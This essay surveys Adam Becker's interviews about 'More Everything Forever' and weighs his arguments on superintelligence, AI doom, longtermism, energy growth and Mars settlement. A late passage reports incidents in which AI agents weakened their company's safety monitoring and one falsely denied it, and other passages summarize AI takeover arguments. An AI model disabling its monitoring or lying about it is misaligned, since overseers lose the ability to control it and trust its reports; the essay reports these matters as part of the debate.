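# Adam Becker's interviews about "More Everything Forever"

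## The book and where Becker talked about it

Adam Becker is an American astrophysicist and science journalist. Basic Books published his second book, *More Everything Forever*, in April 2025. It criticizes the futures that Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos, Sam Altman and other technology billionaires say they are working towards, in which artificial intelligence surpasses people and humanity spreads into space. Becker has since discussed the book in about twenty interviews and public conversations, on podcasts, on radio, on stage and in print. In them he explains its argument to people who have not read it and applies it to events since he finished writing.

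### Becker and his argument

Becker earned his doctorate in computational cosmology, which uses computers to study the history and large-scale structure of the universe, at the University of Michigan in 2012. He explains on his website that in his thesis he asked how much we can learn about the arrangement of matter in the early universe from its arrangement today. In *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*, he told Justin Hendrix (2025) that he knew before starting the doctorate that he would probably leave academia, but he "wasn't ready to be done with physics." He became a science writer, and his first book, *What Is Real?* (2018), was about the unsettled meaning of quantum physics.

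While reporting, Becker found that Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded the data company Palantir, was funding *Inference*, a science magazine that printed creationist articles and attacks on climate science. Rei Takver traces the second book to this discovery in *Q&A*, an interview for the climate news site DeSmog. Becker had at first thought the subcultures he went on to write about were "mostly harmless," but changed his mind when he saw how many people took them seriously.

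Becker's research was in cosmology, not AI, so he worked as a reporter for much of the book. He described his method on StarTalk's *AGI, Immortality, & Visions of the Future with Adam Becker*. He read long essays and books by technology executives and their defenders, answered what he could from his own training, and interviewed specialists in biology and in the areas of physics he did not know. He also asked the executives for interviews, telling them the book would be critical, and almost all declined.

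Becker says the billionaires picture a good future in which trillions of people live in space, functionally immortal and served by superintelligent AIs. He calls this vision wildly implausible and immoral, and argues that no good evidence suggests it will or should come about. In his view, it also feeds fears, such as the fear that a rogue AI will exterminate humanity, which draw effort away from climate change and other present problems. He argues that the vision serves its promoters by hiding a hunger for power, and he traces it to shallow futurism and racist pseudoscience.

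The factual part of this case is separate from the part about motives, since people can profit from a prediction that turns out true or sincerely believe one that turns out false. Becker does not accuse his subjects of faking their beliefs, and he told Hendrix that they are "true believers."

### The vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a proposed AI that could do roughly whatever humans can do with their minds. The term has no agreed definition, as Becker emphasizes. In the Hendrix interview, he describes AGI as a "thing that can do what humans do" and then calls the term "extraordinarily ill-defined." Superintelligence would be an AI far more capable than any human, or than humanity as a whole. Most of the current excitement comes from large language models (LLMs), such as those that run ChatGPT. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of text.

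The singularity is a predicted point at which self-improving technology changes the world faster than people can follow. Its main popularizer, the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil, expects it around 2045. People use the word loosely. *Know how those tech moguls want us to go to Mars?*, a Harvard Gazette report on one of Becker's talks, uses it to mean the point at which technology blends human and machine. That is closer to transhumanism, the aim of using technology to overcome human biological limits, including death. Becker told the StarTalk hosts that believers connect the two by expecting a godlike AI to either grant people immortality or find a way to copy their minds into computers.

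AI doom is the view that advanced AI may well kill or permanently disempower humanity. Much of the worry is about alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. This worry is central to the rationalists, an online community around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that is also concerned with sound reasoning.

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and calculation. Two of its best-known philosophers, Peter Singer and William MacAskill, appear in Becker's book. Longtermism, which many effective altruists hold, is the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority, largely because so many people may live then. Becker tends to treat all of these views as parts of a single ideology. They share some people and funding, but a person can hold one without the others.

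### A book finished before the election

Becker submitted his final edits two or three days before the US presidential election of November 2024, but he could still change a few words after the vote. One of the last changes was to the description of JD Vance, whom the text had called Donald Trump's running mate and who was now vice president-elect. Vance is in the book because he has praised ideas from Curtis Yarvin, a writer who wants to replace American democracy with something close to monarchy. Yarvin's school of thought is called the "dark enlightenment."

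By the time the interviews began, Trump was in office and Musk was cutting federal agencies through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). Early on, Hendrix asked Becker when he had turned the book in. He then brought up a Reuters story he had read that day, which said DOGE was allegedly using AI to search a federal agency's email for anti-Trump sentiment, and compared it to Yarvin's proposal to fire government employees and install loyalists. Becker agreed that the two looked very similar, and later discussed Trump's tariffs. He told Hendrix that he had "never wanted the book to be as timely" as it had become. A fair amount of what he tells interviewers about the second Trump administration is therefore commentary on news that the research behind the book does not cover.

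### Where he spoke

The Hendrix interview, on 27 April 2025, was among the first. Hendrix edits Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit outlet on technology and democracy, and he asked largely political questions about what the industry's leaders believe, how they think about climate change and China, and how much public money and electricity they want for AI. Four days later Becker appeared in San Francisco with the author and journalist Annalee Newitz. The Commonwealth Club's *Adam Becker* (2025) billed the evening as a visit to "the heart of the global tech world." Also in May, he spoke at Harvard with Moira Weigel, who teaches comparative literature, and Max Gladstone, who writes science fiction and fantasy. There he talked mostly about the billionaires as people, including what they think money proves and why they seem so uneasy about having bodies.

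On Emerging Form, a podcast about creative work, the science writer Christie Aschwanden and her co-host asked Becker what it is like to write about something that scares you, why he thinks doubt is a strength, and why he spends time with trees. A community radio station in Colorado, which carries the podcast as KVNF's *Emerging Form*, ran the episode on 10 June. That same month Becker was a guest on Angry Planet, a podcast about war and conflict.

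Nikola Danaylov, who writes under the name Socrates, sought Becker out for his show Singularity.FM, even though it takes its name from an idea that Becker calls a science fiction story. In *Adam Becker on More Everything Forever and Big Tech's Future Myths* (2025), Danaylov calls the book "sharp, timely, and necessary." They discussed it for more than two hours, emphasizing war, climate change and inequality as the crises from which talk of AI overlords and Mars colonies distracts. *Science vs. Silicon Valley with Adam Becker* (2025), an episode of the technology journalist Kara Swisher's interview show, came out ten days later. It covered Mars, effective altruism and the probability of threats to human existence. Vox Media, which distributes the show, introduced Becker as Swisher's "soulmate."

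StarTalk is the most useful interview for the physics. Its main host, Neil deGrasse Tyson, is an astrophysicist. He, the comedian Chuck Nice and the co-host Gary O'Reilly discussed with Becker radiation on the way to Mars, poisonous compounds in Martian soil, the singularity and the prospects for longer lives. As a graduate student, Becker had written to Tyson's museum about what he thought was an error on a plaque giving the size of the universe. Tyson debated it with him by email, then suggested that he explain it to a wide audience himself, and Becker made a podcast episode about it.

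Andrew Keen, who writes about the internet's effects on society, focused on AI. According to the summary on Keen On America, Becker conceded that current systems have some value but called them "solutions in search of a problem" whose ecological harm may outweigh their benefits. This is milder than most of what he says elsewhere. Gil Duran, a critic of Silicon Valley's politics, began with Musk's promise to put a million people on Mars. The transcript of Duran's *Scientist Destroys Elon Musk's Mars Fantasy* is machine-made and carries a warning about errors, so its exact wording may be unreliable. Science of the Times' *Adam Becker*, an episode the hosts titled "The Madness of the Silicon Valley Ultra-rich," was mainly about effective altruism.

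Several of the interviews are written. Becker spoke to Rolling Stone over several video calls for *What Is Up With These Tech Billionaires?* (2025), and said that in his heart the book has a rude "secret title" about its subjects. Benjamin Riley, who writes a newsletter on AI and human thinking, had been recommending the book for months. In *More Everything Forever, MORE MORE MORE!*, Riley presents mind uploading, space colonies and AGI as parts of one project of technological salvation. The technology news site Ars Technica titled its interview "Silicon Valley billionaires literally want the impossible." *Portfolio*, on Becker's website, lists that interview among a selection that also includes appearances on the Canadian radio program Sunday Magazine, C-SPAN's Book TV, the left-wing talk show The Majority Report and the Daily Beast's podcast The New Abnormal.

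Becker's interviews in 2026 followed developments in the industry. Takver's interview, which Naked Capitalism republished in February as *Q&A* (2026), is about climate. It relates Becker's argument to technology companies' turn to natural gas for their data centers, and he describes the billionaires' space fantasies as an "insidious form of climate denial." In April he went on Better Offline, the podcast of Ed Zitron, a persistent critic of the AI business. Their subjects included a possible financial bubble in AI, journalists' own use of AI tools, and SpaceX's plan to put data centers in orbit.

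Becker now also hosts a weekly interview podcast, Dreaming Against The Machine, which started in spring 2026 and had reached its twenty-first episode by 1 September. Its stated purpose is to imagine better futures that are realistic and fair, but its late-summer guests criticized familiar targets. Two fellow astrophysicists, Lucian Walkowicz and Erika Nesvold, explained why they think space colonization is a terrible idea. The next two episodes were about resisting AI data centers and about the AI bubble.

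These programs reached policy specialists, students, science enthusiasts, futurists, climate readers, listeners on the political left and a general public radio audience. The interviewers were mostly journalists, broadcasters and writers, and many praised the book before asking their first question. Few if any of them build AI systems or study the risks Becker dismisses.

| Date | Program or publication | Interviewer | Form |
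|---|---|---|---|
| 27 April 2025 | Tech Policy Press | Hendrix | Podcast with transcript |
| 1 May 2025 | Commonwealth Club | Annalee Newitz | Stage conversation |
| May 2025 | Harvard Science Book Talk | Moira Weigel and Max Gladstone | Panel, covered by the Harvard Gazette |
| May 2025 | Emerging Form | Christie Aschwanden and co-host | Podcast, later on KVNF |
| June 2025 | Angry Planet | The show's hosts | Podcast |
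| 4 July 2025 | Singularity.FM | Danaylov | Audio and video, 2 hours 9 minutes |
| 14 July 2025 | On with Kara Swisher | Kara Swisher | Podcast, 50 minutes |
| Mid-July 2025 | Rolling Stone | Staff interview | Written Q&A |
| Probably 2025 | Riley's newsletter | Riley | Written interview |
| By February 2026 | DeSmog | Takver | Written Q&A |
| 15 April 2026 | Better Offline | Ed Zitron | Podcast, 48 minutes |
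| No date given | StarTalk | Neil deGrasse Tyson, Chuck Nice, Gary O'Reilly | Podcast with transcript |
| No date given | Keen On America | Andrew Keen | Podcast |
| No date given | The Nerd Reich | Duran | Video podcast with transcript |
| No date given | Science of the Times | "Tim and Syma" | Podcast |
| No date given | Ars Technica | Staff interview | Written Q&A |

Some of Becker's recorded interviews are about his earlier book on quantum physics, *What Is Real?* They include his long conversation with the physicist Sean Carroll on the Mindscape podcast, *Adam Becker on the Curious History of Quantum Mechanics* (2019), and an hour of live radio, KQED's *Adam Becker's 'What is Real?' Explores the Limits of Quantum Physics*. The science podcast Ologies reran an interview about *What Is Real?* in March 2026, according to the podcast index StationLM's *Adam Becker*, so it is easier to mistake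 for an interview about *More Everything Forever*. Becker is not among the guests of Tech Won't Save Us, Paris Marx's podcast of technology criticism, in the episodes listed in Marx's *Tech Won't Save Us* (June 2025 to May 2026) or The Nation's *Paris Marx* (end of July to October 2026).

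## Why Becker says superintelligence is not coming

Becker rejects both the hope that a superintelligent AI will save humanity and the fear that one will kill everybody, because he thinks nobody is about to build one. His argument is spread across several interviews.

### A dinner without a definition

In *More Everything Forever, MORE MORE MORE!*, Becker recalled a dinner he attended in Silicon Valley where people who work in AI discussed how long it would be until AGI arrived. None of them had a definition of it. He tells the story in the last chapter of his book.

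Without a definition, the dates are hard to interpret. If two guests both say 2029, but one means a program that can do most office work and the other means a machine that can do anything a person can, they have made different predictions.

Still, a vague word can refer to something real. Biologists have no agreed definition of life, but living things exist. Vagueness also counts against confident predictions in either direction, including the prediction that AGI is not coming.

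Becker is inconsistent about how much he concludes from this point. He told the StarTalk hosts that the idea of a godlike AI was "incoherent" and that it was not coming "because it doesn't make any sense." He claimed less when Riley brought up Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist whose work Becker admires, and suggested that she would not call the attempt to imitate human intelligence "completely bogus." Becker agreed, and said he had not told the dinner guests that their quest was foolish, because he did not believe it was. He thinks it is worth finding out what kind of machine, if any, could do everything humans do, and he credits the AI boom with making people look harder at what that would mean. He objects to the "naive conceptions" of intelligence in the subcultures he wrote about, and he does not expect those conceptions to lead to such a machine.

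It is hard to hold both positions, because nobody can usefully search for a machine whose description makes no sense. What Becker told Riley is easier to defend, but it leaves a lot open, including the chance that somebody builds superintelligence with a better conception of intelligence, or with a method that doesn't need one.

### Is intelligence one quantity?

On StarTalk, Becker said the singularity depends on the mistaken idea that intelligence is a single thing that a computer could keep increasing in itself. "It's not one number," he said. As an example, he told Riley that Peter Thiel had once said that people go into physics to prove they are the smartest in the room, and that humanity would be better off forcing physicists and string theorists to work on AI or longevity. Becker said there is no reason to think a world-class string theorist would be good at either, even with retraining.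 Riley agreed, adding that we can't infer much about chess grandmasters' other abilities from their skill at chess.

The singularity is supposed to happen when an AI becomes good enough at AI research to improve its own design. The improved version is better still at the research, and the process continues until the AI outthinks people at everything. But if skill in designing software does not carry over to other fields, an AI could become superb at it and stay mediocre at biology, persuasion and strategy.

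The cognitive scientist Steven Pinker makes much the same argument, and the fullest reply to it is *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* by Scott Alexander, a prominent rationalist blogger (Alexander, 2026). Alexander quotes Pinker as saying that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander answers that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent again, and that at some point they will pass humans. He says his argument needs nothing more philosophical than that.

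Alexander also defends the idea of general ability. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call *g*, and researchers have found similar patterns in rats and nonhuman primates. He writes that the AI models that translate best are also the best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without specific training in those skills. Pinker (2026) continued the dispute in November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, whose subtitle distinguishes "AI safety" from "AI doom."

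None of this shows that Thiel's plan for string theorists would work. *g* is a statistical tendency, and a gifted physicist would still need years to learn biology. But developers train an AI model on physics, biology and programming together, so the difficulty people have in changing fields is weak evidence about what one model can do.

The futurist and AI safety campaigner David Wood read the book and watched the Singularity.FM interview, then replied to Becker in *The most dangerous book about AI ever written* (2025). Wood thinks the danger comes from an AI's ability to observe, predict, plan interventions and learn from the results, and he does not defend a single scale of intelligence. He imagines chimpanzees who notice that no single quantity "h" captures all the ways in which humans outdo them, and who conclude that they will always control their own future. Humans took control of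 chimpanzees' habitat without beating them on every measure. The analogy counters Becker's inference from "not one number" to "no danger," but it gives no reason to think that AI will gain a similar lead over humans.

Becker also disputes the singularity's timetable. Kurzweil builds on Moore's law, the observation that computer chips double in power at regular intervals, and treats it as one case of a law of accelerating returns as old as the universe. Becker told StarTalk that Moore's law was really a business decision. Chip companies had to spend more and more to keep up each doubling, and the trend has now ended, since nobody can make a silicon transistor smaller than a silicon atom. This is a good answer to Kurzweil's date of 2045. Wood replies that most worries about AI depend on whether enough progress remains for AIs to start improving the design of other AIs, not on a smooth curve.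 He lists specialized chips, synthetic training data and new software architectures as possible sources of that progress. Alexander also expects progress to level off eventually, but sees no good argument that it will do so just below human ability.

### Announcing AGI

Becker told Hendrix that Sam Altman was wrong to expect AGI within four years. When Hendrix remarked that the companies would say it had arrived anyway, Becker agreed that "they will definitely say that it's here." But he said it would not be, at least "not in a meaningful way," and later said more bluntly that "it's going to suck."

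Companies have an obvious interest in announcing that AGI has arrived, and the loose definition would help them do so. It also helps Becker, who could dismiss any such announcement because he did not name anything an AI would have to do for him to accept it. Altman's four years run until 2029. Becker's remark about quality is easier to check, because people can look at what the systems do.

### Three wishes for the climate

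Becker also argues that a real superintelligence would not solve climate change, one of the main benefits its promoters promise. He told Hendrix that Altman's approach to climate change is to build a superintelligent AGI and "ask it essentially for three wishes." He immediately added that Altman's phrase was "three things," so the wishes are Becker's joke. Science News' *Tech billionaires’ vision of an AI-dominated future is flawed — and dangerous* quotes a similar line from his book: "There's no genie inside a computer that will grant us three wishes."

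Becker said that Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, had made "basically the same" proposal a few months earlier. In Becker's paraphrase, Schmidt said that the world will never meet its climate goals, so it should use more energy to reach AGI quickly and let AGI solve the problem. Even in Becker's telling, this differs from Altman's argument, because Altman describes what a superintelligence could do, while Schmidt would gamble on AGI because the world has already failed to cut emissions. Becker blames that failure on politics, so his answer to Schmidt has to be that the politics can still change.

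Becker's central objection is that people already know how to deal with climate change. He acknowledged that some technology is missing, such as machines to pull carbon out of the air, and that more clean energy sources would be nice to have. But he called climate change fundamentally "a problem of political persuasion." He said a superintelligence could solve it only by taking over the world, "and we don't want that."

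A StarTalk host asked Becker why it is crazy to think that an AI smarter than humans could solve problems they cannot. Becker replied that AI systems keep drawing more energy, and that a machine capable of solving global warming would probably begin by telling its makers they should not have built it. He repeated that the solution is already known. He was also doubtful about Altman's hope that AI will discover new laws of physics that remove old limits. He said new laws often impose limits, as Einstein's relativity did with the speed of light.

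Becker is right that a government would not adopt a plan just because it was cleverer. But he separates technology from politics too sharply. In Better Offline's *More, Everything, Forever With Adam Becker* (2026), he praised recent progress in solar power and batteries and said he believed solar was now the cheapest source of energy. Cheap solar panels ease the political problem because voters and companies have less to give up. An AI that made carbon removal or energy storage much cheaper would help in the same way, without taking control of anything. Becker's case is stronger against the idea that the world can burn more fuel now and wait for a superintelligent AI to solve the problem.

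### Doom and the race with China

Becker told Better Offline that the story in which an AI learns to write its own code, makes itself superintelligent and ends humanity is "just a sci-fi fantasy."

Becker dismissed the race with China for the same reason. When Hendrix asked how the people in the book think about China, Becker called it both their "ultimate nightmare" and "a convenient boogeyman." These people say that if they do not build AGI, China will, and will then run the singularity. "I don't care about that because the singularity's not coming," he said. He said he did not know how widely AI developers in China hold such beliefs, though he had heard that the ideas had some following there.

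Becker's argument that superintelligence is not coming removes the most dramatic reason for an AI race, but governments have more ordinary ones. A state that wants to break into a rival's computers or protect its own has reason to care who owns the best tool for finding software flaws. Becker later granted that AI may be useful for finding some of these flaws.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the case for doom in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Book Review*, a sympathetic essay on the rationalist site GreaterWrong, gives the book's thesis as the claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence "under anything like present conditions using anything close to current techniques," everyone will die. The reviewer would add only the word "probably." Becker reviewed the book for The Atlantic in "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying," then discussed it on video with his friend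 Dave Karpf, who writes about technology and politics. In *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*, Karpf says the book's basic problem is that its first part cannot define intelligence and dismisses the question. His notes also record Becker's complaint about the tone, which was that the book reads like the work of a precocious teenager who never outgrew his worst habits.

People who fear AI have an answer to the point about definitions. Kaste (2025), in *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, reported for NPR that they think the machine learning methods behind ChatGPT have made it harder to work out how to align AI with human interests. Soares told Kaste that time was running out to stop a superhuman AI. Wood attributes the difficulty to developers now growing AIs more than building them, so that abilities emerge that nobody specified. On this view,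 developers could produce a dangerous system without understanding intelligence, and their lack of understanding would make it more dangerous.

Yudkowsky and Soares also hold views at one end of a range. *More Was Possible*, Asterisk's review of their book, points out that most researchers who worry about extinction disagree with them in important ways. Many doubt that a single AI will suddenly gain the power to defeat humanity. They expect several competing systems to grow more capable over years, which would give people chances to catch them misbehaving. Arguments against a sudden takeover don't refute this slower version. Short statements of the general case have been scarce, as its supporters admit. In *Understand why AI is a doom-risk in 39 captivating minutes* (2026), Katja Grace, who writes for AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, introduced a podcast version of her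 argument by saying that she had long wanted more such statements.

Wood's most uncomfortable charge is that Becker reasons about AI the way climate deniers reason about warming. Deniers point to conflicting forecasts and conclude that there is plenty of time, and Wood says Becker concludes the same from disagreement about what AGI is and when it might come. Wood shares Becker's alarm about the climate, and agrees that technology billionaires overrate themselves and underrate the difficulty of living on Mars. The comparison with climate deniers is unfair in one way, since scientists have measured global warming and nobody has observed a superintelligence. But Wood is right that being unsure of a danger doesn't show it is negligible, and Becker often reasons as if it did.

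### A bubble, and some code

In April 2026, Becker made a new forecast, telling Better Offline that "we're in a bubble" and that it would crash at some point. He was not sure what would follow. He thought the industry's leaders would try to keep the computing power they had bought and find another use for it. They would like everyone to rent computing from them instead of owning it, he said, and would present some new product as the thing that finally made AI and cryptocurrency work. The other possibility was a public backlash, which he said he would like to see. He thought AI was unpopular outside the technology industry, and that a crash would "supercharge" the hostility in a way the industry was not ready for.

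He gave no date, so his forecast could still come true. But it has little bearing on whether superintelligence is coming, because investors can pay too much for a technology that works, as they did for internet companies in the 1990s.

In the same conversation Becker conceded that AI was changing how people program and "does seem to be able to write some code for some people." Zitron mocked Anthropic's claims about Claude Mythos, a model that the company said could find security flaws in software. Becker agreed that the publicity was a "marketing gimmick," but was "very willing to believe" that the model helped find certain kinds of flaws. He did not think this weakened his larger argument. He said that writing code is a limited task and only one part of a software engineer's job, and that engineers expect AI to take every job because they consider coding the highest human intellectual achievement.

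### The evidence by late 2026

"Some code for some people" soon looked like an understatement. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), the programmer Jarred Sumner described moving a project of about 535,000 lines to another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude.

Becker told Riley that the industry had ended up with "something that produces automatic text" and repeats human biases. That description, like "It's going to suck," is hard to reconcile with AI's recent results in mathematics. Alexander notes that an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how fluids flow and was among the most famous open problems in mathematics. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed OpenAI's AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about the limits of efficient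 computation. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof used a completely new construction.

Becker could still say that proofs and programs are unusual because a computer can check them, and that success there is weaker evidence about work without a clear right answer. Chatbots also still state falsehoods, which his book, according to Science News, predicted would continue until an AI really understood how words connect to the world. Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, found in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the factual questions it could not answer correctly. The figure for Google's Gemini 4 Argon was 4%, so developers seem able to reduce the problem greatly.

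The reports of misbehaving agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, bear most directly on doom. OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). In two others, which ABC News covered in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026), agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one falsely denied it. These incidents are a long way from a takeover, but they show systems slipping out of their makers' control even though no one has settled what general intelligence is, which is roughly what Wood predicted.

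Others still share Becker's doubts about superintelligence. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, responded to Anthropic employees who had said that AI like theirs could kill billions of people within a few years. He insisted that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is able to create a superintelligence.

Opinion on the political left, where many of Becker's listeners are, has begun to divide. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) told readers of The Nation to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), by the journalist Garrison Lovely, accepts that AI poses existential risks and argues that managing them will mean taking on the AI industry's concentrated power. Becker also wants to curb that power, but he calls the danger that motivates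 Lovely imaginary.

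## His case against longtermism, endless growth and space settlement

Many people who fear superintelligence worry that extinction would kill everyone alive and also prevent all later generations from living. This concern leads to longtermism. Becker objects to longtermism on moral grounds, and he objects on physical grounds to the future in space that many longtermists imagine.

### Counting future people

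William MacAskill set out the best-known case for longtermism in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He argues that living later does not make people matter less. If a hiker leaves broken glass on a path and a child cuts herself on it, the injury is as bad in a hundred years as it would be tomorrow. He adds that very many people may live in the future, and that we can affect how their lives go.

The number of future people is large even without exotic assumptions. If the population stayed at ten billion, everyone lived for a century and humanity lasted another hundred million years, ten quadrillion more people would live. Even slightly raising the chance of that future could then be worth more than greatly helping people alive now.

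Longtermists disagree about how far to take this. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* calls long-term effects "one of the most important considerations in ethics." MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves have also defended a stronger version, in which those effects matter most.

Becker told Hendrix that this way of thinking comes from a "will to quantify," in which anything that can't be measured may not matter. He said it treats the universe as "a giant well of resources" that people must allocate efficiently or lose value. To him this "feels really alien" and misses much of what makes life good.

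He gave a fuller account to the cosmologist Brian Keating in *Is It Possible to Live on Mars or are we INSANE?*, an episode of Into the Impossible. He said that anyone who wants to do the most good has to help the most people, and that most people are in the future. He then said effective altruists conclude that adding people always improves the universe, as long as their lives are at least barely worth living.

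Adding up everyone's well-being leads to what philosophers call the repugnant conclusion. Ten billion people with a well-being of 100 each have a total of one trillion. Two trillion people with a well-being of 1 each have a total of two trillion, so the second world counts as better, although nobody in it has a good life. Becker prefers a smaller, happier population. He also said he would not believe anyone who claimed they could measure happiness across all people and generations.

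This is a good objection to adding up well-being, but longtermists don't have to do that. A participant in *Is eventually expanding beyond our solar system necessary*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Greaves and MacAskill's argument plausibly works without such a sum, and that longtermists don't have to focus on preventing extinction. Someone who sees no value in creating extra people can still want to spare the people of the year 2500 a ruined climate or a permanent dictatorship.

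Becker's point about our ignorance of the future is harder to answer. He told Keating that we can hardly estimate what people ten generations from now will need, let alone a thousand. In *What Happens to a Power Fantasy Deferred?*, the law professor Rebecca Tushnet (2026) quotes an example that Becker's book takes from the philosopher Brian Weatherson. The Seven Years' War, which ended in 1763, is about as far in the past as 2300 is in the future. It affected nearly every country, yet even with hindsight nobody can say whether it left them better or worse off. Still, we can be fairly sure that people in 2300 will want a habitable planet, and Becker relies on that kind of confidence when he argues for climate action.

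*More Everything Forever—a new book critique of EA*, Manuel Del Río Rodríguez's reply to the book's chapter on effective altruism, says the book also uses an argument by another philosopher, David Thorstad. Toby Ord, a leading longtermist, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at 1 in 6. If the risk stayed that high in every century, humanity could expect to last only about 600 years, far too short for quadrillions of people to live. Thorstad says surviving for a billion years would require an annual risk of no more than one in a billion, and he doubts anyone can know the risk will fall so low.

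A commenter on Del Río Rodríguez's post answered that ten or more self-sufficient settlements, perhaps on different planets, would lower the risk, because a single disaster would have to reach all of them. That answer makes the very long future depend on settling space, which Becker thinks people cannot do.

### Growth at 3% a year

Becker also told Hendrix that believers in economic growth need energy use to keep growing, which he said is impossible. He assumed growth of 3% a year, which he believed was the rate of the last few centuries. At that rate, he said, people would use all the energy on Earth in "a couple hundred years," the Sun's whole output 1,000 years later, and all the energy in the observable universe a few thousand years after that.

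If energy use grows by 3% a year, it reaches a given limit in ln(limit ÷ present use) ÷ ln(1.03) years, where ln is the natural logarithm. People now use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, or 20 trillion watts. About 174,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth, which is 8,700 times as much. Energy use would equal that amount in about 9.07 ÷ 0.0296 years, or roughly 310 years.

| Limit | Power in terawatts | Years at 3% growth | Years at 2.2% growth | Becker's figure |
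|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 174,000 | 310 | 420 | "A couple hundred" |
| The Sun's whole output | 380 trillion | 1,030 | 1,400 | About 1,200 |
| All stars in the observable universe | Very roughly 10³⁶ | 2,700 | 3,700 | A few thousand more (spoken); 3,700 (book) |

The book's figure of 3,700 years, which Tushnet quotes, implies growth of about 2.2% a year. Becker's spoken gap of 1,000 years between the first two limits also fits 2.2% better than 3%, so he was probably remembering the book's calculation but quoting a rounder rate. "A couple hundred" years is too short at either rate. These errors make little difference to his argument, because even if the estimate for all the stars were ten times too low, correcting it would add only about 80 years at 3%.

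Becker told Takver in *Tech Billionaires’ AI Space Empire Fantasies* that growth would have to stop well before the first limit, or waste heat would boil the oceans. A simple estimate supports him. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which the Earth can lose only by radiating it into space. At 3% annual growth in energy use, this heat alone would warm the planet by about 3°C in roughly 190 years and bring it to the boiling point of water in about 315. The estimate applies to energy from nuclear reactors or from space, but not to solar panels on the ground, which mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway.

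Another reason the last limit is out of reach is that a ship moving at almost the speed of light could cross only a small part of our own galaxy in 3,700 years.

So exponential growth in energy use has to end, and soon on a historical timescale. It is less clear whether economic growth has to end with it. On StarTalk, Tyson pointed out that computers once needed a whole room to cool them, and that better chips may keep reducing the energy each calculation takes. Efficiency has limits too, but an economy could go on improving for some time after its energy use levelled off.

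The calculation also does little to refute longtermism. The earlier example's ten quadrillion people could come from a stable population that lasts long enough without growing. Becker acknowledged to Keating that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose work shaped longtermism, accepts the limits that physics sets. Bostrom argues that humanity should therefore collect usable energy from distant space before the expansion of the universe carries it out of reach. Becker called this "a really bizarre and unhealthy response" to living in a limited universe, but that is a moral objection, which the calculation doesn't settle.

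The argument works better against people who rely on growth. Becker said the investor Marc Andreessen expects AI to remove all limits to growth. Bezos wants people to move into giant space stations because the Earth will run short of energy. Becker told Takver that "Bezos is right" about the shortage, but he disagrees with the solution. At 3% growth, even capturing all of the Sun's output would put off the end of growth by only about 700 years. Bezos's descendants would then face the stagnation he wants to avoid, though he could reply that 700 years is a long time. Becker also rejected Bezos's prediction that millions of people will live in space within a couple of decades.

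### Mars as a backup

Musk wants a million people on Mars by 2050, in a settlement that could survive even if rockets from Earth stopped coming. Becker objects in almost every interview that the gravity is too low, the radiation is too high, there is no air and "the dirt is made of poison."

Martian soil contains toxic compounds called perchlorates. Becker said on StarTalk that they would contaminate any crops grown in it, and that the dust is so fine that settlers would struggle to keep it out of things. The air pressure is so low that water boils below body temperature. He told Duran that a person without a spacesuit would asphyxiate while the saliva boiled off their tongue. Musk has suggested warming Mars by exploding nuclear weapons over its polar ice caps. Becker answered that the caps don't hold enough gas to make a breathable atmosphere, and he told the audience at MaRS's *Infinity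 quest*, a live podcast recording in Toronto, that there would still be no oxygen.

Mars has about a third of Earth's gravity, and nobody knows whether a woman could carry a pregnancy to term there. Becker told Duran that the safe alternative would be for her to spend nine months in a large centrifuge, and that nobody knows how children would develop afterwards either. He thinks it would be wrong to impose such a life on one's descendants.

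Becker exaggerates the danger of radiation on Mars. He told StarTalk that the planet's surface gets about the same dose as open space, and that the stranded astronaut in the film *The Martian* would have died of cancer within a couple of years of returning. NASA's Curiosity rover measured about a third as much radiation on the surface as on its flight there. A round trip with a long stay would involve a dose of about one sievert, which NASA associates with a 5% increase in the risk of fatal cancer. That risk is serious for an astronaut and would be greater for people who lived on Mars all their lives, but it does not make fatal cancer inevitable. Settlers could also live underground, as one of the StarTalk hosts suggested, though Becker replied that they would still have to make their oxygen and bring their food.

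Becker's best argument is against treating Mars as a backup for Earth. Musk often mentions asteroids, so Becker uses the one that killed most of the dinosaurs 66 million years ago. On Computer Says Maybe, a technology podcast hosted by Alix Dunn, he described how falling debris heated the atmosphere, possibly making the surface as hot as an oven for a few minutes. Some mammals sheltered and survived. No mammal could survive unprotected on Mars, so even that day Earth was more habitable than Mars.

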